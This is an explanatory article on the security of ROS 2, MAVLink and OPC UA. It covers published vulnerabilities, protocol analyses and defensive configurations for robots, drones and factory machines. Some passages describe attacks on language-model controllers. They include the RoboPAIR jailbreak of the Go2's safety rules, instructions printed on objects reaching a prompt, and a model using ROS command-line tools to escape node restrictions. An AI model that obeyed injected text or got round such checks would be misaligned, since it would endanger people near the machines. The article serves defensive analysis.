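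The other weaknesses they found can be exploited without stolen keys. DDS authenticates participants, but when several publishers are permitted on a topic, a receiving node cannot reliably tell which one sent a message. The researchers tested this on Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars, where many packages share a topic for positions. One node published false positions under another's label, and the car's estimate of its location drifted away from its true position. In another test, Autoware copied internal diagnostic data from a topic that SROS2 could protect to a public topic meant for display screens.

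Systems that combine ROS 1 and ROS 2 are the least secure. Many owners connect older ROS 1 software to ROS 2 through a bridge that passes messages between topics of the same name. Anyone can join the ROS 1 side, so Xia and colleagues could use the bridge to read images from a camera that SROS2 protected and to turn its picture upside down.

The researchers recommend closing off the internal functions, tying each enclave to one node, adding the sender's identity to every message and inspecting packages before installation. To help with inspection, they wrote a tool that predicts which topics a package will use, and it found 92.6% of 539 topics. The ROS 2 developers acknowledged the problems and discussed them at a meeting, but the paper reports no fix.

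### Robots on sale and the advisories of 2026

A security feature that owners have to configure is useful only if manufacturers leave it on or at least make it possible to use. The clearest recent example of a manufacturer failing to do this is the Go2, a popular robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-27509* (February 2026) records that several firmware versions had no DDS authentication or authorization on a topic that accepts programs for the robot, so anyone on the same network could send it code. VulnCheck's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* credits Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng with the discovery and rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10, taking into account that the robot's user has to do something before the attack succeeds. There seems to be no publicly confirmed fix.

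Requiring an attacker to be on the same network offers less protection than it seems to. The survey of four-legged robots describes a separate flaw in how Unitree's robots, including its G1 and H1 humanoids, set up their Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. The robots all shared one built-in key, and an attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control and perhaps spread from robot to robot. The survey also reports that RoboPAIR, a method for making a robot's language model ignore its safety rules, succeeded every time on the Go2, so an attacker can either manipulate the model or bypass it.

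Security varies widely among other manufacturers. On the Vision 60, a robot dog that several armies use, the internal router gave a network address to any device plugged into an external port, and according to the survey the ROS 2 system behind it often ran without authentication. Xiaomi's CyberDog runs ROS 2 with Cyclone DDS and reportedly came with a simple default password for remote login. Boston Dynamics' Spot, which uses mutual certificate checks and separate keys for each robot, is the usual benchmark. Almost nothing is public about the security of ANYmal, an inspection robot for oil platforms and power plants. It has no published audit and no disclosed vulnerability, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the first explains the second or the reverse.

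Switching security on also adds code that can have bugs. In February 2026 the developers of Fast DDS, the DDS implementation that Xia and colleagues used in their tests, disclosed a group of flaws, several of which exist only when DDS Security is enabled. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64098* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one in which tampering with the security fields of a discovery message makes the software run out of memory and stop. GCVE (2026) describes another, which affects the messages participants use to exchange and renew their keys. The severity ratings are not much of a guide, because INCIBE rates its flaw "low" while releasealert.dev's *CVE-2025-62599* gives 8.6 to a nearly identical one under an older scoring system.

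These flaws are a reason to update but a poor reason to leave security off, because they let an attacker stop a robot's communication, whereas an unprotected robot accepts the attacker's commands. One of the worst flaws does not depend on the security mode. AKAOMA's *CVE-2025-62799 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* describes a memory error that any unauthenticated sender could trigger, causing a crash and possibly code execution. Fast DDS versions 2.6.11, 3.3.1 and 3.4.1 fix this error and the two memory flaws in discovery messages. A robot's owner usually has to wait for the manufacturer to pass on such an update.

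Programming errors of this sort get patched within months. Stale permissions, exchangeable enclaves and messages that don't identify their sender have lasted longer because they follow from how SROS2 and publish-subscribe systems work. Some owners now replace DDS with Zenoh, a newer protocol that ROS 2 also supports. That should remove the bugs in DDS products, though Zenoh will have its own. In 2022, Deng and colleagues expected replacing DDS to help little because they traced the flaws to SROS2 rather than to the protocol below it. They were considering alternatives to DDS in general and did not test Zenoh.

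### 0.2 or 2 metres per second

Suppose the owner of the warehouse robot has avoided all of these problems. Every node has its own enclave, the software is up to date and no key has leaked. The robot weighs 50 kilograms, and its motor controller reads the target speed from a velocity topic. One node, the driver, has a permissions file that allows it to publish to that topic.

The driver publishes a command to move at 0.2 metres per second, a slow creep, and then another to move at 2 metres per second, a gentle jog. DDS delivers both because each comes from a participant with a valid certificate, arrives unaltered, contains a number as the format requires, and uses a topic listed in the permissions file.

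A command to drive at 2 metres per second is much more dangerous to anyone standing in the aisle than a command to drive at 0.2. A 50-kilogram robot has 100 joules of kinetic energy (½mv²) at the higher speed and 1 joule at the lower. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, its stopping distance (v²/2a) is 2 metres at the higher speed and 2 centimetres at the lower. The permissions file cannot allow one command and block the other, because it controls separately whether a node may publish or subscribe but has no field for a maximum speed. Xia and colleagues describe a node with access to a topic as having "full privilege" on it.

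The gap is tolerable with conventional software because granting the permission means trusting a known piece of code. A programmer wrote the code that calculates the speed, probably set an upper limit, and could test it on likely inputs.

When a language model controls the node, the certificate still belongs to the driver program, but the model chooses the speed. The model may have confused metres with centimetres, followed an instruction printed on a box, or planned around a false distance reading that reached it as text. None of these errors changes anything that DDS checks. By authorizing the program to set the speed, the owner has in effect authorized everyone whose words reach the prompt to set it too.

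Topic permissions can still help if the owner denies the model's node permission to publish on the velocity topic and gives it a separate topic for requests. A small checking program reads the requests, applies a speed limit, and is the only node allowed to publish on the velocity topic. DDS does not enforce the limit, but it prevents the model's node from bypassing the checking program. Separate topics also make it possible to apply a stricter limit to the model than to a joystick. If both publish on the velocity topic, the motor controller cannot do this, because the messages it receives do not identify their sender.

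This arrangement depends on how well the programs are separated. Some connectors, including ROSA, give a model access to ROS's command-line tools, which Xia and colleagues used as one way to escape a node's restrictions. If the checking program's enclave is on the same computer and the model's tools can read it, the model can be led to start a node under the checker's name and publish any speed. The operating system has to keep the keys where the agent's process cannot reach them, because SROS2 does not.

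Withdrawing a permission is also harder than granting one. A supervisor who notices that the model is following somebody else's instructions might issue a new permissions file that omits the request topic. But Deng and colleagues showed that a running node keeps its old rights until it restarts, so the supervisor has to stop the program or the robot.

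## MAVLink: optional signatures and the PX4 advisory of 2026

MAVLink, the drone protocol, has no permissions file like ROS 2's, which at least distinguishes one program from another. Its only built-in protection is an optional signature, which devices make and check with one shared secret key.

Every MAVLink packet has a message type, a short payload, a checksum, and numbers identifying the sending system and component. Many packets only report something, such as the aircraft's position or a regular heartbeat that shows the sender is still there. Others change what the aircraft does. A ground station uses them to start the motors, upload a mission (an ordered list of waypoints and actions), set the home position the drone returns to when something goes wrong, and define a geofence (a boundary the drone must stay inside or outside). PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*,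 a guide for manufacturers, warns that on an open link the same protocol also gives access to the flight controller's files and command shell.

Anyone can write any sender number into an unsigned packet. The ground station program QGroundControl uses system number 255 by default, according to its *Telemetry Settings*, and another program can use 255 too. The checksum catches transmission errors, but calculating it requires no secret, so a forger can produce a correct one.

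Message signing is off by default for practical reasons. MAVLink has to work over slow radios, and a signature makes every message longer. Both ends also need the same key before they can communicate, which is awkward on a test bench where developers often swap parts and ground stations. PX4's guide calls the default "intentional for development and testing" and says that production drones must secure the link. MAVLink 2 introduced signing, so a port that still uses version 1 cannot sign its messages.

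### The 13-byte signature

Signing adds 13 bytes to the 12 that MAVLink 2 already puts around each payload. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* divides them into three fields. One byte identifies the link, such as Wi-Fi or a telemetry radio. Six bytes hold a timestamp, which counts units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015. The last six bytes are the signature itself:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link identifier + timestamp)

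The plus signs mean joining the pieces end to end. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits, and even the smallest change to the input changes the result unpredictably. The sender and receiver each store a copy of the 32-byte key. The receiver repeats the calculation with its copy and compares the results. An attacker who changes the altitude in a genuine packet therefore needs a new signature, and cannot calculate one without the key.

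Keeping only 48 of the 256 bits saves 26 bytes per packet and still leaves 2⁴⁸ possible signatures, about 281 trillion. A forger sending 1,000 packets a second with random signatures would need about 8,900 years on average for one success. The timestamp also has 48 bits and counts in units of 10 microseconds, so it lasts about 89 years and runs out in 2104.

The key can be much easier to guess than the signature. Guessing a random 32-byte key is impractical, but MAVLink also allows keys made from a phrase the user types. QGroundControl makes its keys this way, by hashing the phrase with SHA-256, so they are only as strong as the phrase. The other inputs to the signature are sent in plain text, so an attacker who has recorded signed packets can test guesses without sending the drone anything. A long random phrase makes guessing the key impractical. MAVLink also advises developers to strip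 signatures from telemetry logs, because owners often share logs and an attacker could collect the signatures.

### Replayed, readable and unsigned messages

An attacker without the key can still record a signed command and send it again. To prevent this, the receiver drops any message whose timestamp is not higher than that of the last message from the same system, component and link. It also drops any message more than a minute behind its own clock. If an attacker replays a recorded "land" command ten seconds later, the autopilot has normally received newer messages from the ground station and ignores the copy. The receiver compares timestamps separately for each link because a packet sent by slow radio may arrive after a later one sent by Wi-Fi.

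This depends on the autopilot having roughly the right time, which many flight controllers lack when they start up. MAVLink recommends saving the timestamp at least once a minute. According to the current edition of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, PX4 saves it only when the owner installs a key and when the autopilot shuts down properly. Most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery, so the saved time is usually from the day the key was installed. Until the autopilot gets the current time again, it has little basis for recognising a replayed old recording.

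Signing does not encrypt anything. Anyone who can receive the signal can read the drone's position, its mission and the commands it gets.

Receivers can also accept some messages without a signature. MAVLink leaves these exceptions to each developer but suggests a few, such as status reports from telemetry radios and anything that arrives over a USB cable. It also suggests an option to accept wrongly signed messages, provided that the screen shows a conspicuous warning, so that the owner of a lost drone with a corrupted key can still see where it is.

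PX4 accepts unsigned heartbeats and radio status reports on every link. Receivers that report nearby aircraft and collision warnings generally cannot sign their messages, so PX4 accepts these unsigned too, but only on links the owner has set up for such a receiver. If it accepted them on every link, an attacker could send false aircraft reports to the drone's traffic avoidance, and the drone might react to them without receiving any forged command.

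### CVE-2026-1579

On 31 March 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory about PX4's default of accepting unsigned MAVLink messages. Dolev Aviv of Cyviation, an aviation cybersecurity firm according to DroneDJ's *Major PX4 drone software vulnerability raises hijacking concerns*, had reported the weakness to CISA. The CVE Program's record, *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026), lists it as CVE-2026-1579. According to the record, when signing is off, anyone with access to the MAVLink interface can send any message, including those that open an interactive shell.

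CISA's severity scores for the vulnerability are 9.8 out of 10 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026) had no separate assessment when it was last updated, a day after publication. The scores are high because an attack over a network can give complete control of a drone without a password, special skill or any action by the user. They do not measure how many drones an outsider can reach, and neither the NVD entry nor the advisory estimates that number. An attacker must first get access to the radio link, the network or a cable, which may be easy with an unprotected telemetry radio and very hard with a drone behind a well-run VPN.

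CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) reports no known public exploitation. It lists transportation, emergency services and the defence industry as the affected sectors. In emergency services and defence, an outsider's ability to read the radio link may matter almost as much as the ability to send commands over it.

The record lists only one affected version, v1.16.0 SITL ("software in the loop"), a build that runs the autopilot on an ordinary computer with a simulated aircraft. It marks all other versions as unaffected by default, which is misleading because the cause is a default setting, not a bug in one release. Version 1.18, the stable release in early December 2026, still accepts every message if nobody has installed a key, so updating the firmware alone gives no added protection against this attack.

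The official remedy is to turn on signing for all links except USB. CISA adds its standard advice to keep control systems off the internet and behind firewalls, and to use a VPN for remote access. PX4's guide lets manufacturers either sign messages or protect the link underneath MAVLink, for example with an encrypted radio or a VPN. It makes a good case for link protection, which relies on well-reviewed cryptography and also hides message content. The guide says that experts audited the signing protocol when it was a draft, but that nobody has audited PX4's implementation.

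The guide makes whoever builds the drone responsible for choosing and setting up one of these methods. This is reasonable up to a point, since the PX4 project cannot know which radio a manufacturer will use. But the designers of ROS 1 also relied on others to keep the network private, and the scans found robots that had been left exposed. A buyer usually cannot tell whether the manufacturer followed the guide.

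### How signing reached the autopilots

PX4 was slow to adopt signing. In an undated forum thread, *Message Signing In PX4*, John asked whether the project planned to support it. He had found a proposal for PX4 open since 2021 and an abandoned one for QGroundControl. A developer replied that encrypting the connection would probably be better than adding more to each message.

An earlier edition of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* describes the project's first design, and PX4's release notes for version 1.18 describe its replacement. They differ in several ways that affect security:

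| | First design | Version 1.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching signing on | A setting, off by default, and a key | A key alone |
| USB connections | Exempt if the owner chose | Must sign like any other link |
| Installing the first key | Over USB only | Over any link, with the motors disarmed |
| Changing the key | Over USB only | Over any link, signed with the old key, with the motors disarmed |
| Unsigned air-traffic messages | Accepted on every link | Accepted only on links for traffic receivers |

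The new design follows the MAVLink standard, so any ground station that supports signing can work with it. It is stricter in most respects but looser about where the first key comes from. Until a drone has a key, it cannot check who is sending one, so anyone who can reach the link can install their own key and lock the owner out until the owner deletes the key file from the drone's memory card. PX4's guide therefore advises installing the key over a cable before the drone ever uses an untrusted link. The first design prevented this problem by accepting keys only over USB, so the change does not seem to be a pure improvement.

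PX4's documentation is unclear on whether the version named in the advisory could sign messages. Signing is not among the changes listed in the notes for version 1.17, which became stable after the advisory and made MAVLink 2 the default. Yet according to the notes for 1.18, anyone who used signing in 1.17 must install the key again.

Version 1.18 also fixed several faults in signing. In one, a key meant for an onboard computer could end up in the autopilot as well. Another let the autopilot accept a message recorded on one link and replayed on a different one. A third sent the largest messages unsigned, which made streamed flight logs unreadable. Such faults are normal in young code, but they make the missing audit more concerning.

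ArduPilot is less strict about signing. Its *MAVLink2 Signing* page explains how to set up a key with Mission Planner, its main ground station program. The autopilot then ignores unsigned commands on every serial port that uses MAVLink 2, except USB. Anyone who connects by USB can change or erase the key, so an owner can easily replace a lost key, but a stranger with a cable can also tamper with it. Ports that use MAVLink 1 still accept unsigned commands. A ground station without the key still receives telemetry, so an owner can let other people watch a flight without letting them control it.

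QGroundControl now also supports signing. A user can store several named keys, and the program tries each one on incoming signed packets until it finds a match. It sends a new key to the drone in an ordinary message, and QGroundControl warns that anyone who intercepts the key can send commands. MAVProxy, a text-based ground station, has the same weakness because it sends the key in plain text, according to ArduPilot's *Packet Signing*.

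### One key for every device

A survey drone might work with a pilot's ground station and carry an onboard computer that plans the route, a camera, and a gimbal that keeps the camera level. With some exceptions, PX4 doesn't forward unsigned messages from one device to another, so every device that communicates through the autopilot, including the camera, needs the same key as the pilot's ground station.

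MAVLink uses the same key to make and check signatures. Any device with the key can sign a message under any system and component number, so a camera that has it can send a command as system 255, the ground station's number, and the autopilot will accept it. A valid signature therefore proves that the sender has the key but, as PX4's documentation notes, does not identify the sender. After a crash, investigators cannot use the signatures in a message log to determine whether the pilot or the route planner sent the command that caused it.

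The key also does not limit which commands its holder may send. MAVLink signing has no equivalent of DDS's topic permissions, so a device that only needs to point a camera can also order the drone to shut off its motors in flight. If a language model flies the drone through the onboard computer, it has the pilot's full authority, and the autopilot cannot use the signature to limit it to a lower speed or a smaller area.

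To revoke trust in one device, the owner has to land the drone, disarm the motors, and install a new key in the autopilot and in every device that remains trusted. PX4 has no automatic way to do this.

Separate keys would help a little. The MAVLink standard allows an autopilot to keep several, such as one per connection, but the common C and Python libraries support only one per link, and PX4 uses a single key throughout. Public-key signatures would help more, because each device would sign with its own private key and the autopilot would need only the public keys. *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a 2026 post on ArduPilot's forum, proposes signing commands with public-key signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Signing took about half a millisecond on a fast processor (not a flight computer), which is fast enough for most commands. But each signature takes up about 4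 kilobytes, some 300 times as much as the current signature block, and a forum member replied that this was "untenable" for most uses. Ordinary public-key signatures can be as short as 64 bytes, so size is mainly a problem for the quantum-resistant kind. Both kinds would only identify who sent a command, so someone would still have to write rules about what each sender may do.

### Valid commands and unsafe flights

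An autopilot can also respond dangerously to a properly signed command from the right person. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) looked for logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot. A logic flaw makes the software do something its designers did not intend, without crashing it.

The team used language models to find the flaws. One agent read the code and suggested what might go wrong, a second wrote a test and ran it in a simulator, and a third read the flight log to see whether the predicted behaviour had occurred. In a preliminary trial with one known flaw, none of the four models found it when given the full source files, but the best model found it in all three attempts when given only the relevant pieces. The researchers therefore built a database that traces each MAVLink command through the code.

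The first agent made 428 suggestions. The team set aside 235 because testing them would have required real hardware, such as a camera or a winch. Of the 193 that went on to testing, the third agent rejected 46 and reported 147. Two experts then checked those by hand and threw out another 40. After the team merged two pairs of duplicates, 105 flaws remained:

| Kind of flaw | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
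| Poor handling of command values | 57 | ArduPilot can treat a negative number of repetitions as a very large one |
| Parts of the autopilot disagree about its state | 29 | PX4 can show that it is holding position while it flies on |
| Departure from the MAVLink standard | 11 | PX4 also reads one field as a compass heading, which the standard does not intend |
| Safeguard not applied | 8 | Some commands skip the geofence check |

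In the second example, an operator who paused the drone because of an obstacle would see the display change to "hold" while the drone kept approaching. Several of the cases the team describes in detail involve no-fly zones. PX4 did not reliably recheck a loaded mission when the operator added a new zone, so the drone could fly straight into that zone. Its automatic return could also take the drone to a home position inside a zone. In a narrow corridor between two zones, the manoeuvre meant to take the drone out of one could push it into the other, and back again, until somebody took over.

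These flaws matter when a system relies on the autopilot to contain a bad command. A geofence is an obvious safeguard against a sender who makes mistakes, because it is meant to work whatever the sender intended, but the study found that PX4 does not always enforce it. The 57 flaws in handling values are a concern when a program composes its own commands, because it does not use the ground station menus and number fields that may stop an operator from entering a negative repeat count or a fence with no radius.

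All the tests ran in simulation, some of the 105 flaws are minor, and Liang and colleagues do not show that an attacker has used any of them. But 105 is probably too low for the code they examined. They never tested the suggestions that needed hardware, and some of the 46 that the log-reading agent rejected may have been real, since it missed 6 of 25 flights with a real flaw in a separate trial. The study also left out sensor software and the low-level controllers that keep the aircraft stable.

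Signing would not prevent any of the 105, since each begins with a command that the autopilot accepts. They have to be fixed in the autopilot's own code, and the study reports no fixes by either project. PX4 1.18 rejects commands and mission items that fill in fields they do not use, which removes one way for a sender's mistake to pass unnoticed. Its release notes do not link this change to the study.

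## OPC UA: a secure design with insecure deployments

Unlike MAVLink signing, OPC UA (the standard that connects factory machines) identifies each program and each user separately, and lets a server limit what each user may read, change or run. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security examined the specification and found no systematic errors. But a secure installation depends on many settings, and most installations that researchers have found on the internet had at least one wrong.

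### From a connection to a command

An OPC UA server usually runs on or near a machine's controller and presents the machine as a tree of items. (The standard calls them nodes, but unlike ROS nodes, they are not programs.) An item may be a variable, such as a temperature, or a method, which is a function that other programs can run. A client is any program that connects to the server, such as the software behind a control-room screen.

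*A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OPC UA* (Diemunsch, Hirschi and Kremer, 2025) describes the steps a client takes from connecting to a server to sending it a command. The client first opens a secure channel. Every program has an application certificate and a trust list of the certificates it accepts. The client and server check each other's certificates against these lists, then agree on temporary keys for the messages that follow.

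The security mode determines what those keys do. "Sign" lets the receiver detect altered or forged messages, and "SignAndEncrypt" also hides their content. "None" provides neither protection and is meant for debugging and exploring a network. A separate setting, the security policy, selects the cryptographic algorithms.

The client creates a session inside the channel, and a user logs in to it with a password or a personal certificate, or anonymously if the server allows that. The session identifies the person using the program, which the channel has already identified. The client and server renew the channel's keys from time to time, an operator can hand a session to a colleague at the end of a shift, and a session can move to a new channel if the old one fails. Factories need this flexibility because they cannot stop a process whenever a connection drops, but it makes the protocol complicated.

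The client can now ask to read a variable, write to one or run a method, and the server checks whether the user's role has permission for that item. A server could let a maintenance tablet read a robot's motor temperature but refuse its request to start a job. The OPC Foundation's *Practical Security Recommendations for building OPC UA Applications* (2026) advises giving every user and role as few permissions as possible on every item. As with topics in DDS, permission to write a speed does not restrict which value the client writes, so the machine's own program has to reject dangerous values.

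Industry groups publish standard data models for OPC UA, including one for robotics, according to lecture notes by LMU (2026). A factory robot usually works alongside conveyors and presses, and a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, coordinates them. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes PLCs as collecting a plant's data and providing its control points, and OPC UA as connecting them to higher-level software. Robots that run ROS can use ROS messages for the same purpose. OPC UA thus tends to carry jobs, settings and status reports, while the robot's controller works out the movements, so an intruder is more likely to start the wrong job or falsify a reading than to steer a single joint.

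### 1,114 servers on the public internet

In *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020), Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues measured how well owners configure OPC UA's security settings. From February to August 2020, they scanned the public IPv4 addresses every week for OPC UA's default port. Only about one in 2,000 of the computers with that port open ran OPC UA. Each scan found between 1,761 and 2,069 OPC UA systems, many of which only listed the addresses of other servers. Their results cover the 1,114 full servers in the last scan, which were mostly industrial devices.

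They concluded that 92% of these servers had a deficient configuration. That figure combines faults of very different gravity:

- 270 servers (24%) offered only the mode None, so a client could not protect its messages even if its owner wanted to.
- 280 servers (25%) offered protection, but only with algorithms that had been out of favour since 2017.
- About 35% offered modern algorithms and then presented a certificate too weak for them, usually because it relied on an old hash function.
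- The remaining few per cent protected their messages properly but let anyone in without a login.

An old hash function is worth replacing, but exploiting it takes far more effort than connecting to a server that has no protection at all. The more worrying figure is the 44% that gave strangers access to their data and functions. (The paper's abstract gives 24% for missing access control. The body and the conclusion give 44%, which matches the count of 493 servers.)

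The team looked through the items on those 493 servers without changing any values or running any methods. From the names, they classified 295 as production systems and 42 as tests, but could not classify the other 156. Nine in ten servers let an anonymous visitor read more than 97% of their items. A third let the visitor change more than a tenth of their items, including a variable that apparently set a fill level. On 61% of the servers, the visitor could run more than 86% of the methods. None of the method names suggested that the method would directly move a machine, though some methods could change the server's own settings. Other parts of the same plants may have been better protected.

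The scans also found one certificate on 385 devices in 24 different networks. Certificates are supposed to tell devices apart, but anyone who extracted the private key from one of these devices could impersonate the others. Dahlmanns and colleagues told the manufacturer in April 2020. It replied that distributors and operators did not read or understand the manual, and in June it sent security information to all its customers. Three months later, the affected devices still had the same configuration. Over the study, the number of devices with that certificate grew from 263 to 387, which suggests that a distributor kept copying it to new devices.

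The overall share of deficient servers stayed between 91% and 94% over the seven months. Diemunsch and colleagues still cited the study in 2025 as evidence about real deployments, but its percentages describe only servers that anyone could reach over the internet in 2020. Owners who put a controller on the open internet may be less careful than most, but owners who trust their firewall may see less reason to configure OPC UA properly.

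### Who fills the trust list

Dahlmanns and colleagues blamed insecure deployments on the number of settings. *Security Analysis of Vendor Implementations of the OPC UA Protocol* (Erba, Müller and Tippenhauer, 2021) identified a more specific cause in the trust list.

A web browser comes with a list of authorities that vouch for websites. Factories cannot easily use the same system, because their networks are often cut off from the internet and their machines have no public names that an outside authority could check, so someone has to install the first certificates on each device. In the 2020 scans, 99% of the certificates were self-signed, which means no authority had vouched for them.

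Erba and colleagues examined 22 commercial products, mostly servers for PLCs, and 16 free software libraries, from which they built 11 servers and 15 clients. Of these 48 systems, 38 had a problem:

| | Products | Library servers | Library clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security features | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Trust list missing or unexplained | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Trust list off by default | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Certificates first exchanged over an unprotected connection | 10 | 1 | 1 |
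| No problem found | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 11 | 15 |

A program whose trust list is missing or disabled still encrypts its traffic, so the fault is hard to notice. It accepts any certificate and may therefore set up an encrypted channel with an impostor. The researchers tested this on systems they had built from the libraries. A fake server could collect a user's password because the client encrypted it with the fake server's key. A fake client could send commands, and an attacker acting as both could also show operators normal readings while the process went wrong.

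The products' most common problem is that their manuals tell the installer to let the two devices connect, wait for the unknown certificate to arrive, and then mark it as trusted. If an attacker is on the network at that moment, the installer may approve the attacker's certificate. The standard permits this procedure on the assumption that trained staff approve the certificates. Erba and colleagues consider this assumption flawed because people are bad at spotting manipulated certificates. The procedure is probably safe enough on an isolated workbench, but many devices join a network that is already running.

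One of the 22 products was Codesys, an automation platform used by more than 400 manufacturers. Four of the others were built on it, and all four had copied the procedure from its documentation. The team worked from the products' manuals without access to the products themselves, so these results show what an installer who followed the manuals carefully would end up with. Manuals also change, as with Honeywell's product, which had no security features when the team examined it and gained them after a draft of the paper came out.

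The researchers recommend delivering the first certificates separately, for example on a USB stick or as a QR code on the device, and refusing secure connections until someone has filled the trust list. However, someone has to carry the USB stick around the plant, and someone in the supply chain could replace the QR code. For large plants, the OPC Foundation recommends a Global Discovery Server, a central service that issues and renews certificates and updates the trust lists. Only 5 of the 48 systems supported one, and a new device still needs a trusted way to connect to it for the first time.

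### Eight flaws in the standard

A correctly configured plant can still be vulnerable because of mistakes in the OPC UA standard itself. To look for such mistakes, Diemunsch and colleagues condensed 528 pages of specification into a model for ProVerif, a program that tries to prove security properties of protocols. The attacker in the model controls the network and may have stolen some long-term keys. For a given property, ProVerif may prove it, find an attack, or fail to decide.

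One of the central properties concerns who sent a request:

S accepts request R as coming from user U on client C ⟹ U sent R to S from C

Each accepted request must also match a different sent request, which rules out replays. The researchers made exceptions for cases where stolen keys made impersonation trivial. The options for algorithms, modes, logins and stolen keys gave the model 7,056 configurations. A proof for a configuration with many features also covers every simpler one, so they did not have to check each separately.

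Researchers found eight flaws in version 1.05.03 of the OPC UA standard, which they classified in their conference slides as five attacks and three weaknesses. Six of the flaws also affect version 1.04, which was the version in the international standard IEC 62541 at the time.

| What goes wrong | What the attacker needs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| After a handover, the server takes a delayed request for the next user's | Control of the network | New rules prevent the gain in rights, but logs can still name the wrong user |
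| The server attributes a request to the wrong client program | Another client's key, and a server set to accept any certificate | Fixed |
| The attacker logs in as a user who has a personal certificate | The server's key and another client's key | Accepted for now, with stronger logins planned |
| The attacker takes over a session when the channel renews its keys | The client's key, and mode Sign | Sign to be off by default |
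| The attacker takes over a session when it moves to a new channel | The client's key, and mode Sign | Sign to be off by default |
| The server confuses two users of the same client | The server's key | Linking new channel keys to old ones is under consideration |
| Passwords lose their extra protection in mode SignAndEncrypt | The channel's temporary keys | Advice to encrypt passwords separately |
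| The attacker poses as the server | A server set to accept any certificate | Stricter checks |

The release candidate of version 1.05.04 includes the fix for client identity, the handover rules and the stricter checks. The OPC Foundation acknowledged all eight flaws but left some partly open, mainly because a full fix would stop new devices from working with installed ones. It regards the theft of a server's private key as an extreme case. That view is defensible for a well-run plant, but less so for the owners of the 385 devices that share a single certificate, because careless disposal of one device could expose the key to all of them.

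Several of the flaws occur because the protocol has separate layers for channels, sessions and users and does not tie them together firmly enough. After a handover, for instance, the session keeps the same token, which is sent with every request, so nothing in a late request shows which user sent it. The flaw with the wrong client program was introduced with elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer and supposedly stronger option in version 1.05. This option left empty the field that identifies the intended receiver in the older RSA option.

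The proofs show that, if no key has been stolen, OPC UA meets every goal the researchers set except identifying the right user after a handover. ProVerif proved that requests stay confidential for nearly the full range of features. Proving who sent a request was harder, and the tool gave no conclusive result for the most complex configurations.

In its June 2026 recommendations, parts of which date from 2018, the OPC Foundation still advises developers to choose either Sign or SignAndEncrypt, although it has decided to disable Sign by default. SignAndEncrypt is the better choice unless other equipment has to monitor the traffic.

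### Two attacks on the cryptography

ProVerif treats encryption as perfect, and Diemunsch and colleagues modelled only OPC UA's own binary protocol, not connections over HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol. Tom Tervoort of the Dutch security company Secura found problems in both areas that their analysis left out.

Most encrypted internet traffic relies on TLS, a standard that cryptographers have attacked and repaired for decades. OPC UA has its own design instead, which drew Tervoort to it, according to FlowFuse's *OPC UA Protocol Security* (2026). The abstract of Tervoort's August 2025 conference talk, *No VPN Needed?*, adds that companies often use OPC UA without a VPN because the protocol has its own protection. In those cases, a flaw in that protection may be enough to let an attacker in.

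He developed practical attacks that use two flaws to bypass application authentication, the check on which program is connecting. CISA's March 2025 advisory *Siemens OPC UA* describes how the flaws affect the .NET version of the OPC UA software. CVE-2024-42513 affects HTTPS connections and is rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity under CVSS 3.1. CVE-2024-42512, rated 7.4, affects an old security policy called Basic128Rsa15, where small differences in a server's response time reveal secret information.

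The OPC UA standard deprecated that policy in 2017, but 715 of the 1,114 servers that Dahlmanns and colleagues examined in 2020 still offered it. Owners often leave old policies enabled so that old clients can connect, but this leaves a server exposed even if it also supports modern algorithms.

Conference Intel's *No VPN Needed?* (2025), an AI-written review of the talk, reports that five of the seven implementations Tervoort tested were vulnerable in their default configurations. FlowFuse reports that he said the underlying issues affected at least seven products. The two figures are compatible if the other two implementations were vulnerable only with non-default settings, but neither figure comes from a published test report.

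Version 1.5.374.158 of the .NET software fixes both flaws. The software is numbered separately from the standard, so a product that follows the newest standard may still contain the old code. When the advisory came out, Siemens had updates for several products, including two versions of WinCC, its control-room software. It had no fix available for others and planned none for two. Some of the affected products have HTTPS connections off by default, which protects anyone who has left them off from the more serious flaw. CISA knew of no attacks that used either flaw. Owners who cannot update can turn off Basic128Rsa15 and unneeded HTTPS connections, where the product allows it.

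### Language models as OPC UA clients

Developers have started connecting language models to OPC UA for much the same reason they connect them to ROS. Industrial machines tend to have touchscreens with deep menus, and *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) proposes letting the operator type or say what the machine should do. A language model turns the request into OPC UA operations, which can read, write or monitor live data on a PLC. Because this bypasses the menus, the limits they set have to be enforced some other way.

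In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), each machine offers its skills as OPC UA methods, which language model agents can call as tools through MCP. This gives the agents narrower access than letting them write to variables. A method for gripping a part can check that the gripper is empty and the door closed before acting, whereas a program that writes directly to the gripper's variables may skip those checks. How much safety this adds depends on who wrote the method and whether they expected callers to make mistakes.

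Some limits exist only in the model's instructions. In *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff, 2025), a general-purpose model planned and ran a multi-step process through MCP, and its task included handling the constraints. This early test suggests that a model can run a process without the elaborate formal descriptions that engineers otherwise have to write. However, a constraint that the model itself applies is weak protection, because text that misleads the model can also make it drop the constraint.

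In OPC UA, an owner can give the agent its own application certificate and user account, with permission to read many items and run a few methods but not to write anything. The server enforces these permissions whatever the model outputs. These controls don't help on a server that gives anonymous users full rights, as many did in 2020.

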